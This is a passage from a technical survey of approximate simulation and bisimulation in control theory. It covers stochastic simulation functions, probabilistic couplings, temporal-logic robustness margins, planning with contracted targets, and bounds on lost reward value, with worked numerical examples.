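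The bound holds over an unlimited time horizon, so the probability that T1 ever enters an unsafe set is at most the probability that T2 ever comes within ε of it, plus V(start)/ε². Julius and Pappas let the noise act after the inputs to both systems are fixed, so choosing T2's input does not require predicting the noise.

For example, let T1 be x+ = (0.5 + 0.1w)·x, where w now has standard deviation 1, and let T2 be z+ = 0.5z. Then V = (x − z)² + x²/74 is a stochastic simulation function. If both systems start at 1, V gives an upper bound of 15% on the probability that |x − z| ever reaches 0.3, while the true probability is about 0.3%.

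Bounds are often this loose because the argument uses only the average of V. *Performance assessment and design of abstracted models for stochastic hybrid systems* (2014) also found loose bounds for a system with random jumps that Julius and Pappas had studied. It instead simulates many pairs of trajectories and discards the few largest gaps, which gave tighter bounds but covers only a finite time.

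In this example the noise fades as x approaches zero. The noise in the opening example does not fade, and no finite stochastic simulation function exists for it. If one did, the probability of ever reaching ε would be below 1 for large enough ε, but it is 1 for every ε.

A weaker condition lets the average of V rise by up to a constant ψ per step. If V starts at 0, the probability that the gap reaches ε within N steps is at most N·ψ/ε². *Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves a finite-time bound of this kind and extends it to unlimited time when ψ = 0.

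*Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) applies the weaker condition to a network of 500 subsystems and reports that the gap stays below 1 for 10 steps with probability at least 88%. That bound requires ψ to be about 0.0125. The printed formula gives ψ = 0.05, which would lower the bound to about 52%, perhaps because the formula uses the full width of a grid cell when the rounding error is only half that width.

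### Comparing moves and comparing trajectories

Stochastic simulation functions compare trajectories, whereas computer scientists, including Desharnais and colleagues, have usually compared the probabilities of single moves. Abate (2011), in *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes*, surveys both approaches and gives an example in which they disagree. Two processes move from state x to 0.4·x·w and 0.3·x·w respectively, each with its own normally distributed w. From any state, both are equally likely to move to a positive or a negative number, so they are exactly bisimilar under a relation that distinguishes only the sign. But if the first starts at 100 and the second at 1, their next states are typically about 40 and 0.3 in size.

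Conversely, two systems can have almost the same trajectories but transition probabilities that differ as much as possible. If one system always stays at 0 and another always stays at 0.001, the probability that the next state is 0 is 1 for the first system and 0 for the second.

### Coupling two random moves

*Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) allows for differences in both distance and probability. A Markov decision process is a system whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and a chosen input. To compare two such systems, the paper uses a coupling, a joint distribution for two random outcomes that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

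Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.50 and coin B with probability 0.51. If we toss them separately, they agree half the time. Instead, we can draw one number uniformly between 0 and 1, and let A show heads if it is below 0.50 and B show heads if it is below 0.51. Each coin keeps its probability of heads, but they now differ only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which has probability 0.01. No other joint draw, or coupling, can make them differ less often, because B's probability of heads is 0.01 higher than A's.

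The relation of Haesaert and colleagues has two tolerances, ε for distance and δ for probability. It consists of a set R of pairs of an abstract and a concrete state, together with an interface, such that

1. the outputs of every pair in R are at most ε apart;
2. for every pair in R and every abstract input, the interface chooses a concrete input for which some coupling of the two next states puts them in R with probability at least 1 − δ;
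3. some coupling of the initial states also puts them in R with probability at least 1 − δ.

*ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) uses couplings in a similar way, but with a single tolerance for the probability that a coupling leaves unmatched.

A controller does not generate the real system's noise, so it cannot draw both outcomes together. It measures the concrete state, then draws the abstract state from the coupling conditioned on that measurement. If B is the real coin and shows heads, the controller sets A to heads with probability 50/51 and to tails otherwise. If B shows tails, it sets A to tails.

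An intermediate model helps to find ε and δ for the opening example. It is the original system with its noise cut off at 0.15, which is three standard deviations. The two systems can be coupled so that they differ with probability 0.27% per step. Because the cut-off noise is bounded, T2 follows the intermediate model to within 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Haesaert and colleagues prove that both tolerances add along a chain of models, which gives ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.27%. Cutting off the noise at 0.2 instead gives ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.006%.

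### How δ accumulates

The controller may lose the relation at any step, and the definition guarantees nothing after that. The probability of keeping it for N steps is at least (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.01, the probability of losing it within 50 steps can be as high as 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Haesaert and colleagues use the exponent N + 1 because the coupling of the initial states can also fail. Any probability guaranteed using the abstract system must be reduced by the probability of losing the relation.

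| δ per step | Within 50 steps | Within 1,000 steps | Within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

For any fixed δ above 0, the bound tends to 100% as the horizon grows, so the guarantee becomes uninformative. Failure probabilities also accumulate across components. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) gives a combined δ of 1 − (1 − δ1)(1 − δ2)…(1 − δN) for N agents, while the combined ε is the largest of the agents' individual values. Ten agents with δ = 0.001 each have a combined δ of about 0.01.

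The same growth appears in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025), which treats systems that jump at random times. If the jump probabilities have a tolerance of 1% and the rates are exact, the chance of reaching a goal in time can differ by up to 39% over a period with 50 expected jumps. Keeping the difference below 5% requires a tolerance of about 0.1%.

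The accumulated bound is often far too high, because δ has to cover the worst pair in the relation. If the relation in the opening example contains all pairs with a gap of at most 0.2, the worst pairs have a gap of exactly 0.2, and their next gap exceeds 0.2 with probability 2.3%. This gives δ = 0.023 and a bound of 68% for 50 steps. If the systems start at the same value, the true probability that the gap exceeds 0.2 within those steps is below 3%, because the gap is rarely near 0.2.

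Haesaert and colleagues tested their method on the heating of a two-zone office building. The abstract system leaves out the noise and the outdoor temperature. The interface corrects the whole predictable part of the error at every step, so only the latest noise remains. They chose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073. In a simulation of 200 steps, the gap between the two systems exceeded ε 4 times, compared with an upper estimate of 15. Most of the difference comes from δ, which seems to be calculated as if the noise were equally strong in every direction. With their noise matrix, the probability of exceeding ε is about 0.025 per step, or 5 times in 200 steps.

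A larger ε would make exits rarer, but it would also narrow the range that the abstract system has to reach and stay in. The task was to bring both zones to between 20.5 and 21 degrees and keep them there. With ε = 0.16, the abstract system's range is only 0.18 degrees wide, and at ε = 0.25 it shrinks to a single point.

### Where the guarantee does not run out

After each exit in the heating study, the controller reset the abstract temperatures to match the real ones and continued. Each step after a reset again has a failure probability of at most δ, which limits how often the gap exceeds ε but does not restore the theorem's guarantee for the whole run.

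The bound stays useful over an unlimited horizon if δ = 0. Haesaert and colleagues show that δ can be 0 when the two systems share their noise. In the opening example, let T2 be z+ = 0.5z + v, where v is w rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.02. The two noises never differ by more than 0.01, so the gap never exceeds 0.02, even though w is unbounded. The computer can calculate w from two successive measurements of x.

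If δ is above 0, a guarantee without a time limit is still possible for tasks that end. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) accounts for δ while it computes the controller, instead of subtracting the total afterwards. Dynamic programming works out the probability of success backwards from the goal, and the robust version lowers it by δ for every step that the system still has to take. Suppose the abstract system reaches its goal with probability 0.2 at each step. The guaranteed probability of success v then satisfies

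v = 0.2 + 0.8v − δ,

so v = 1 − 5δ, which is 95% for δ = 0.01. The task takes five steps on average, so it loses about five times δ. A task such as staying in a region forever has no last step, and its guarantee still falls to zero.

Another option is to bound the average gap at each step instead of the largest gap over the whole run. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) does this for networks of incrementally stable systems, with a bound that does not grow over time. In the opening example, the root-mean-square gap never exceeds 0.058 if both systems start at the same value. Such a bound suits tasks that depend on typical accuracy, but it does not bound the chance that the gap ever exceeds ε.

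Discounting later steps also keeps the total error finite, because errors still accumulate but later ones get little weight. Abate shows that if one-step probabilities differ by at most p, a distance that discounts each later step by a factor c stays below k·p, where k is the largest value of n·c^n. For c = 0.9, k is about 3.5.

Over short horizons, relations with ε and δ can give much tighter guarantees than simulation functions. In a five-step example, *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis of General MDPs via Approximate Probabilistic Relations* (2019) guarantees a gap of at most 20 with probability at least 97%. An earlier method based on simulation functions gives an upper bound of 88% on the probability that the gap exceeds 15, and that bound covers only the first of its two stages of simplification.

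### Learning a stochastic simulation function

Nadali and colleagues extended their neural method to random systems in 2025. They again train an interface and a function V on a grid of sampled state pairs. V must now be at least α(gap), where α is an increasing function, here α(r) = log(1 + r). For each sample, they simulate the next step many times with different noise and require the average of V to decrease. By the argument of Julius and Pappas, the probability that the gap ever exceeds ε is then at most V(start)/α(ε).

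They transferred controllers between four pairs of systems and ran 10,000 simulations for each of the first three.

| Transfer | Allowed gap | Reported bound on the probability of exceeding it | Share of simulations that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 1 to 2 variables | 0.1 | 5.3% | 0.03% |
| Vehicle, 3 to 5 variables | 1 | 7.1% | 0.52% |
| Pendulum, one joint to two | 0.1 | 14.3% | 8.7% |

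The fourth transfer, from a ship model with three variables to one with six, has no guarantee because it would need too many samples.

The reported bounds are doubtful. As printed, the method requires the average of V to fall by a fixed margin from every sampled pair, but V can never be negative. For the first vehicle, the reported bound implies that V starts at about 0.005, so it cannot fall by the required margin of 0.049. To avoid this, the method would have to let V rise slightly on average, and its guarantee would then cover only a finite time.

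The number of samples is a second problem. With the stated grid widths, the check needs about 6 × 10^27 pairs of states for the larger vehicle and 10^18 for the pendulum, which no computer could process in the 2 to 2.5 hours that training took. The stated confidence of 99% also applies to the average at a single pair, not to all pairs at once. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the bounds. They show that the learned interfaces usually keep the outputs close, though the pendulum exceeded its allowed gap in about one run in twelve.

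## Which yes-or-no goals survive a tolerance

Approximate simulation keeps the outputs of two systems within ε of each other, but many requirements have a yes-or-no answer that a small shift can change. For example, a small shift in a robot's path can make it miss its charging station. An answer for the abstract system therefore carries over to the concrete one only if no shift of up to ε could reverse it.

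### Safe sets and targets

A system T1 is safe if the system T2 that approximately simulates it stays more than ε away from the unsafe set. If T2 comes closer, the test is inconclusive. Take the scalar pair x+ = 0.5x + w and z+ = 0.5z, let both start at 0, and suppose an engineer has proved only ε = 0.3. The abstract state z stays at 0, while x can rise towards 0.2 without reaching it. T1 is therefore safe if outputs of 0.25 or more are unsafe, but not if outputs of 0.15 or more are, since x can reach 0.15 in two steps. The test is inconclusive in both cases because z is less than 0.3 from the unsafe set. It was also inconclusive for the six-variable model in the hundred-variable experiment of Girard and Pappas.

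Targets need a similar allowance. For any set of outputs, the contracted set contains only the outputs whose ε-neighbourhood lies in the set, and the expanded set contains every output within ε of the set. With ε = 0.1, the target [0.4, 0.7] contracts to [0.5, 0.6] and expands to [0.3, 0.8]. If the concrete output stays within 0.1 of the abstract output, it is in [0.4, 0.7] when the abstract output enters [0.5, 0.6].

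### Always, eventually and until

Many tasks combine several targets and obstacles, often in a fixed order. Engineers write such tasks in temporal logic, which builds formulas from statements of the form "the output lies in the set S". Three operators connect these statements to time:

- "always p" is true if p holds at every time;
- "eventually p" is true if p holds at some time;
- "p until q" is true if q holds at some time and p holds at every time before that.

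Operators can be nested. "Eventually (A and eventually B)" requires a robot to visit region A and then region B, and "always eventually A" requires it to keep returning to A forever. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "eventually within 2 seconds".

A formula is either true or false for a given signal, so its truth value doesn't show whether a small change to the signal would reverse the result. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the example of a rule that whenever a signal falls to −10, it must rise to 10 within 2 time units. The paper plots two signals that obey this rule, one of them so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail.

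### The robustness margin

Fainekos and Pappas therefore replace true and false with a number, the robustness margin. They compute it from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. For "the output lies in S", the margin is the distance to the nearest output outside S. If the output is not in S, the margin is minus its distance from S.
2. For "not p", it is the margin of p with the opposite sign.
3. For "p and q", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "p or q" the larger.
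4. For "always p", it is the smallest margin of p at any time, and for "eventually p" the largest. A time limit restricts which times count.

"Until" combines the last two rules. Each time t gives a number, which is the smaller of q's margin at t and p's smallest margin before t. The margin of "p until q" is the largest of these numbers.

Suppose a signal takes the values 0, 0.3, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.2, and the task is to reach [0.4, 0.7] while always staying below 0.8. The margins for the target are −0.4, −0.1, 0.15, 0.1 and −0.2, so "eventually" has margin 0.15. The signal comes closest to 0.8 at 0.55, so "always" has margin 0.25. The whole task has the smaller of these two margins, 0.15.

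If a signal satisfies a formula with a margin greater than ε, every signal that stays within ε of it also satisfies the formula. Moving an output by at most ε changes the margin of "the output lies in S" by at most ε. The other rules preserve this limit because they only reverse signs or take the smallest or largest of a collection of numbers, and if each number changes by at most ε, so does the result. The margin of the whole formula therefore changes by at most ε, however long the formula is, so a margin above ε stays positive.

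A positive margin implies that the formula is true. This holds for a single set by definition. "Always" and "and" take the smallest of several margins, and if that is positive, all of them are. "Eventually" and "or" take the largest, and if that is positive, at least one of them is. Similarly, a negative margin implies that the formula is false, so the result also holds for "not". If the margin is exactly 0, the formula may be true or false.

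The theorem lets engineers verify infinitely many trajectories with a few simulations. For example, suppose x' = −x and x starts anywhere between 0 and 1. It must stay below 1.1 and fall to 0.2 or less within 3 seconds. Trajectories that start within 0.1 of each other stay within 0.1 of each other, so five simulations, from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cover all the starting points. The simulation from 0.9 has the smallest margin, about 0.155, which is more than 0.1, so every trajectory meets the task. In *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, Fainekos and Pappas combine the margin with approximate bisimulation to verify linear systems with uncertain parameters.

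### Planning with smaller targets and larger obstacles

Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, turn the theorem into a recipe for mobile robots. Their robot has a limited acceleration, and the abstract system is a point that moves at any velocity up to a speed limit. The recipe has four steps:

1. Find an interface and its precision ε.
2. Contract every region that the robot must visit or stay in, and expand every region that it must avoid.
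3. Plan a path for the abstract point that meets the task with the modified regions.
4. Let the interface steer the robot along the path.

The formula determines which regions to contract. Fainekos and colleagues first rewrite it so that "not" appears only directly in front of the name of a region. A "not" marks a region to avoid, and the other regions are ones to visit or stay in.

The same region can be both a target and an obstacle. In their main example, the robot starts in area 1, must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and must then return to area 1 and stay there, avoiding areas 2 and 3 on the way back. The planner therefore uses a contracted version of area 2 for the visit and an expanded one for the return. While the abstract point is in the ring between the two, the robot might be on either side of the true border, so the planner counts the point as neither inside nor outside.

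The interface is the same kind as the one for the ring-shaped region in the section on hybrid systems, and its precision is again twice the speed limit. With a speed limit of 0.5, ε is 1 in a workspace about 100 units long and 60 wide. The robot needs an acceleration of up to 0.5475. Fainekos and colleagues divided the modified workspace into 40 cells with 73 connections between neighbours. An automaton with 5 states tracks progress on the task, and combining it with the cells gives 205 states. A search of these states found a route of 22 moves between cells. In the simulation, the robot's path was almost identical to the abstract one because the speed was so low.

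In the second example, the robot must visit two areas in turn forever without touching an obstacle in the middle of the workspace. The speed limit is 3, so ε is 6. A gap between two obstacles must now be more than 12 units wide, and a target must have room for a circle of radius 6.

Fainekos and colleagues argue that the main benefit is a smaller planning problem, because the planner works with two position variables instead of two positions and two velocities. Making the border larger than the interface requires can also account for the robot's size or bounded inaccuracies in its model.

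Some losses come from how the recipe changes the regions. Expanding a polygon by exactly ε rounds its corners, so Fainekos and colleagues keep the edges straight by moving each side outwards by ε instead. A right-angled corner of the expanded obstacle is then 1.41ε from the original corner, which can block a safe route.

Contraction can rule out more valid plans when a task contains "or". Suppose a robot must always be in the hall or in the corridor, which share an open border. Contracting each region separately leaves a strip of width 2ε along the border that belongs to neither, so no plan can cross it. Yet a robot on the border could move in either direction without breaking the requirement. The computed margin is also too small there, since it is 0 on the border. Fainekos and Pappas prove only that this margin never exceeds the true distance to failure. In this case, an engineer can avoid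 the problem by treating the hall and the corridor as one region.

### Targets that vanish

Contraction can remove a target completely. The target [0.4, 0.7] shrinks to [0.5, 0.6] at ε = 0.1 and to the single point 0.55 at ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.2 nothing is left, so the planner reports that the task is impossible.

The concrete system may still reach the target easily. The vehicle from the section on hierarchical control follows a moving point to within 0.2 metres if the point moves at up to 0.2 metres per second. Suppose the vehicle has to reach a position between 0.4 and 0.7 metres, and the point moves to 0.55 and stops. The vehicle's error is at most 0.2 when the point stops and then shrinks by 63% per second. After about 0.3 seconds it is at most 0.15, so the vehicle is inside the target. The recipe misses this plan because it uses one value of ε for the whole run, although the error is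 largest while the point is moving. Halving the speed limit reduces ε to 0.1 and leaves the point a target of [0.5, 0.6], but the plan takes twice as long.

The goal "x equals 0.5 exactly" doesn't survive any positive tolerance ε, even with a slower plan, because contracting a single point by ε leaves the empty set. Even a signal that reaches 0.5 has a margin of 0. A designer's best option is to replace the goal with an interval such as [0.45, 0.55], which survives as long as ε is at most 0.05. The opposite goal, "x never equals 0.5", can have a large margin, because expanding the point by ε gives an interval of width 2ε that the abstract system can avoid.

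Goals that a signal approaches only in the limit also have no margin. Fainekos and Pappas point out that e^(−t) tends to 0 but does not satisfy "eventually x is at most 0", because it is positive at every time. The margin is 0, and lowering the whole signal by 0.001 would make the formula true.

### Deadlines and sampling

If matched outputs are close at the same moment, a plan that reaches the contracted target within 10 seconds also brings the concrete system to the true target within 10 seconds. If the relation allows timing to differ by up to τ seconds, it guarantees only that the concrete system arrives within 10 + τ seconds. To guarantee the original deadline, the abstract system must reach the contracted target within 10 − τ seconds.

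When a task requires the system to stay in a region, a timing tolerance of τ shortens the guaranteed stay by τ at each end. If the abstract system is in the region from second 20 to second 25, the concrete one is certain to be there only from 20 + τ to 25 − τ. If the abstract system stays for less than 2τ, the concrete one may not match that stay at all. If the tolerance applies to each move separately, the lost time grows with the number of moves, as with the controller that was 36 seconds behind after 3,600 updates.

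Some relations compare outputs only at sampling times. Fainekos and Pappas use the margin to show that a formula also holds between samples. Suppose a temperature changes by at most 1 degree per second and a computer samples it ten times per second. Every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, so the temperature is always within 0.05 degrees of a sampled value. If "always below 21 degrees" holds for the samples with a margin of more than 0.05 degrees, it holds at every moment. Formulas with time limits also need enough samples within each limit.

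### Proving that a goal is out of reach

A failed search does not prove that a goal is unachievable unless the abstract system can also follow the concrete one. Approximate bisimulation guarantees that it can, as does alternating approximate bisimulation when the environment also makes choices.

If ε = 0.1 and the concrete system can reach [0.4, 0.7], then the abstract system can reach the expanded target [0.3, 0.8]. So if a search shows that the abstract system cannot reach [0.3, 0.8], the concrete system cannot reach [0.4, 0.7].

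If the abstract system can achieve the contracted goal, the concrete system can achieve the original. If the abstract system cannot achieve the expanded goal, the concrete system cannot achieve the original. If the abstract system can achieve the expanded goal but not the contracted one, these results don't determine whether the concrete system can achieve the original.

The sampled system x' = −x + u shows how wide this gap is. Let u take the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and let x start at 0. The goal is to reach x ≥ b. With u = 1, x comes arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, so the goal is possible exactly when b < 1. The table shows what we can prove with a grid.

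| ε | Grid cells from −1 to 1 | Proves the goal possible for b up to | Proves the goal impossible for b above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.025 | 64 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

The undecided range is about 2ε wide and always contains the true limit of 1. A finer grid narrows it, but the case b = 1 remains undecided for any grid.

Bisimulation also helps verification, because if the abstract system reaches an unsafe output more than ε away from every safe output, the concrete system can also reach an unsafe output.

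### How far from the best controller

Shrinking a goal by ε can also make a controller more cautious than necessary. Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, calculates how much such a controller can lose compared with the best possible one.

For safety, Girard defines a controller as a set of permitted inputs for each state. The best safety controller permits every input that any safety controller permits, which leaves the most freedom for other objectives, such as saving energy. To approximate it, Girard computes the best controller for the abstract system and the contracted safe set. The concrete system may use any input that this controller permits in at least one related abstract state. Since the permitted inputs depend only on the current concrete state, the abstract system does not have to run alongside the concrete one.

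He proves that the resulting controller permits every input that the best controller would permit if the safe set were smaller by 2ε on each side. The 2ε arises because the proof translates a controller from the concrete system to the abstract one and back, and each translation requires a margin of ε. Repeating the calculation with the expanded safe set gives a second controller that permits every input the best one does. The best controller therefore lies between two computable controllers.

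Girard tested this on the boost converter from the section on finite models. The safe set was a square with sides of 0.5, where the current stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 and the rescaled voltage between 5.4 and 5.9. With ε = 0.05, the abstract system had 169,744 states in the contracted square, and the search ended after two rounds. The expanded square required 383,161 states and four rounds. The theorem guarantees that his controller permits at least as much as the best controller for a square with sides of 0.3.

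For reaching a target, Girard compares worst-case arrival times, counted in sampling steps. His controller is never slower than the fastest controller for a target and a safe set that are both smaller by 2ε on each side. A search with the expanded sets gives a lower bound on the best possible time. In the converter example, the target is the same square, the safe set is a larger square around it, and ε is 0.1. The two searches used about 674,000 and 1.5 million states.

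The theorem can stop limiting the arrival time while the contracted target is still nonempty. The comparison target has sides of only 0.1 at ε = 0.1, and above ε = 0.125 it is empty, so the theorem gives no limit. At ε = 0.125 the contracted target still has sides of 0.25, and the search may well find a controller.

As ε shrinks, the bounds converge to the best controller's arrival time, provided that a slight change in the goal changes the best controller only slightly. Girard notes that an earlier method by Mazo and Tabuada also bounds the arrival time from above and below, and with weaker assumptions about the abstraction, but that nothing indicates its bounds converge to the true value. His own method needs an approximately bisimilar finite model, which for the converter relies on incremental stability.

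### Goals with room to spare

A search for a controller can fail even though one exists, because the abstraction may include more outcomes than the real system has (see the section on finite models). Liu and Ozay (2016), in *Finite abstractions with robustness margins for temporal logic-based control synthesis*, build abstractions with an explicit margin for disturbances and for what happens between samples. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) proves that if some control strategy achieves a goal robustly, an algorithm can construct a strategy that also achieves it, though perhaps less robustly.

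This is because the extra outcomes in the abstraction act like a disturbance. A robust strategy tolerates disturbances up to some size, and a fine enough grid keeps the effect of the extra outcomes below that size. The constructed strategy may tolerate less than the original because the grid uses up part of the tolerance.

In the earlier example x' = x + u, where a cell grows 2.7 times wider in one second, keeping x in an interval of width 0.05 requires cells no wider than about 0.018. A fine enough grid exists for any interval of positive width. But any disturbance moves x away from 0, so a controller that holds x at exactly 0 has no margin and can't be found with any grid.

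The result does not specify in advance how fine the grid must be, because that depends on the margin of a strategy that nobody has found yet. After a failed search, an engineer still doesn't know whether to refine the grid or give up. Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, addresses this problem for controllers that update their input at sampling times. He proves that an algorithm can decide whether there is such a controller that still achieves the goal when a small disturbance perturbs the system's equations. Decidability alone does not bound the algorithm's running time.

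## How much value is lost when a goal is graded

Many goals are a matter of degree. A room at 20.9 degrees is almost as good as one at 21, and a robot that stops 10 centimetres from its charger is better placed than one that stops 2 metres away. Engineers describe such goals with a reward, which assigns a number r(y) to every output y. The value of a trajectory with outputs y0, y1, y2, … is

r(y0) + γ·r(y1) + γ²·r(y2) + …

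The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps from now counts about half as much as one now. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95.

### From output gaps to value gaps

Let L be the reward's Lipschitz constant. If two trajectories stay within ε of each other, their rewards differ by at most Lε at every step, and their values by at most

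Lε + γ·Lε + γ²·Lε + … = Lε/(1 − γ).

For L = 1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 4 and the largest possible value is 20. The bound is 20% of the largest possible value for any γ, because both are proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

The scalar pair x+ = 0.5x + w and z+ = 0.5z comes close to the bound. Both start at 0, and the reward is 1 − |output|. The abstract state z stays at 0, which gives a total reward of 20. If the disturbance w is always 0.1, the gap between x and z grows towards 0.2 and the total reward for x is about 16.4, a loss of about 3.6.

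In other cases the bound is far too high. Without the disturbance, if the two systems start 0.2 apart, the precision is still 0.2, but the gap halves at every step, so the values differ by at most 0.38. An engineer who knows how fast a simulation function decays can get a tighter bound by adding up its values step by step instead of using ε throughout.

### Carrying over an optimal plan

Suppose a planner finds the best plan for the abstract system, with value A, and an interface makes the concrete system follow it. The concrete system then achieves a value of at least A − Lε/(1 − γ).

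To compare this with B, the best value the concrete system could earn, we need the other direction too. If the two systems are approximately bisimilar, the abstract system can follow the best concrete trajectory to within ε, so A is at least B − Lε/(1 − γ). Together, the two inequalities show that the carried-over plan earns at least

B − 2Lε/(1 − γ).

In the example the loss is at most 8, and it can be that large. Suppose the concrete system chooses once between a constant output of 0.7 and a constant output of 0.3, and the reward equals the output. In the abstract system both choices give 0.5, so the two systems are approximately bisimilar with ε = 0.2. Because the choices are equally good in the abstract system, the planner may pick the one that gives 0.3. The concrete system then loses 0.4 at every step, or 8 in total.

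If the environment also makes choices, "value" means the worst-case value, and both directions require alternating simulation. In stochastic systems, the relation can fail at each step with probability δ, which adds to the loss.

Reducing the guaranteed loss to 1 requires ε = 0.025. With six variables that behave like the sampled system x' = −x + u, the grid then grows from about 260,000 states to 69 billion.

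### When only one direction holds

If the concrete system can follow the abstract one but not vice versa, the first inequality still holds. The plan has a guaranteed value, but that value may be far below the best one.

The vehicle from the section on hierarchical control follows a moving point to within 0.2 metres if the point's speed is at most 0.2 metres per second. Suppose the target is 10 metres ahead and the reward, collected once per second, rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the target, so that L is 0.1 per metre. The point takes 50 seconds to arrive, and its best plan has a value of about 7.0. Subtracting Lε/(1 − γ) = 0.4 leaves the vehicle a guaranteed value of 6.6. But the vehicle could reach the target in about 8 seconds, with a value of about 15.9, by accelerating at 0.6 m/s² for half the distance and braking at the same rate for the other half. This acceleration is no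 more than the interface may need.

The reverse direction alone gives an upper bound. If the abstract system can follow the concrete one, no concrete controller can achieve a value above A + Lε/(1 − γ). The bound doesn't provide a controller, but it can show that an existing one is close to optimal.

### Arrival times

The time needed to reach a target is also a graded quantity, but it is not a Lipschitz function of the outputs, because a trajectory that stops a millimetre short of the target never arrives. *Symbolic Approximate Time-Optimal Control* (Mazo and Tabuada, 2010) therefore changes the target, as in the previous section, instead of the reward.

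They need an approximate alternating simulation that carries controllers to the concrete system, and an ordinary approximate simulation in the other direction. The fastest arrival time in the concrete system then lies between two numbers that a computer can find by searching the finite model:

- The upper bound is the fastest time to the contracted target if the model's transitions always turn out badly for the controller.
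- The lower bound is the fastest time to the expanded target if the controller may choose among the possible outcomes of each input.

The first example is a cart on a line whose input is its acceleration, between −1 and 1. The target contains all states with position and velocity between −1 and 1. The example uses ε = 0.15, a sampling time of one second, and a grid spacing of 0.3. From position −6 with velocity 6, the bounds on the time to reach the target are 9 and 29 seconds, and the controller from the finite model took 14 seconds in simulation. From rest at position 3, the bounds are 2 and 7 seconds, and the controller took 3 seconds.

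Mazo and Tabuada give a time of 12.66 seconds from the first state for a classical optimal controller. That controller is optimal for reaching the exact origin, so it is not the fastest way into the larger target. Accelerating and braking at full strength reaches the edge of the target in about 11.8 seconds, so the controller from the finite model is about two seconds slower than the best possible one. This loss is much smaller than the upper bound of 29 allows. The bound is so high because it is calculated from the worst outcome at every step, while the real controller measures the state every second and so detects which outcome occurred.

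Girard's bounds tighten as ε shrinks but require approximate bisimulation. Reissig and Rungger (2017), in *Symbolic Optimal Control*, prove convergence without it. The total cost in their problem is the sum of a cost for each move and a final cost when the controller decides to stop, and forbidden states and inputs have infinite cost. The finite model gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost, which converges to the best achievable cost as the model becomes more precise, even if the best cost is a discontinuous function of the state. If the problem has a solution from every state in a closed and bounded region, a precise enough model yields a controller that works throughout that region and needs only rounded measurements of the state. However, convergence alone does not show how far the cost obtained with a particular grid is from the best cost.

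### Rewards that jump

Let the reward be 1 if x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the abstract system stays at 0.51 and the concrete one at 0.49, the abstract system earns 20 and the concrete one earns nothing, so a gap of only 0.02 loses the entire value. The bound does not apply because the reward has no finite Lipschitz constant, and reducing ε does not help if the outputs can still lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

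One remedy is to plan with a more cautious reward. For every output z, let rε(z) be the smallest reward of any output within ε of z. The concrete output is always within ε of the abstract one, so the concrete system's value is at least the plan's value under rε. This holds for any reward, even one with jumps. In the example with ε = 0.02, rε is 1 only for outputs of at least 0.52. Under rε, a plan that stays at 0.51 has value 0 and one that stays at 0.53 has value 20, so the planner moves away from the threshold if it can. This applies the previous section's set contraction to rewards.

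Another option is to change the goal. If the reward rises evenly from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6, L is 5 and the values differ by at most 100ε. This bound is 2 for ε = 0.02. For ε = 0.2 it is 20, which guarantees nothing.

A jump in the reward causes a smaller loss of value if the system only passes through it. Suppose the abstract output rises by 0.1 per step, again with ε = 0.02. At most one output lies within 0.02 of the threshold, so the two systems can receive different rewards at only one step, and their values differ by at most 1.

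### Rewards on quantities outside the outputs

An approximate simulation relation compares outputs only. If the reward depends on anything else, no ε bounds the loss, not even ε = 0.

Suppose the vehicle carries fragile cargo, and the reward decreases as the vehicle's acceleration or its distance from the target increases. The output is the position, and the abstract point has no acceleration, so the planner scores a plan that moves back and forth near the target no worse than a steady one with the same average distance. On the vehicle, the interface turns each sudden reversal into an acceleration of up to 0.6 m/s².

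The designer can add the missing quantity to the outputs, but the relation must then keep that quantity close in the two systems too. Suppose the output includes velocity. When the plan reverses from 0.2 to −0.2 m/s, a vehicle following it is still moving at about 0.2 m/s, so the velocity gap is about 0.4 m/s, twice the planned speed. Acceleration is even harder to match, because the abstract point's velocity jumps. To keep these gaps small, the planner would need a model with more variables, which removes part of the simplification.

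The goal therefore has to determine the outputs. A relation built for a task about position cannot support a later task about energy or wear, however small its ε is.

### Models that are right on average

Engineers often test a model by its average error, which is easier to measure than its largest error. But the average error is not enough if a planner then searches the model for the best plan.

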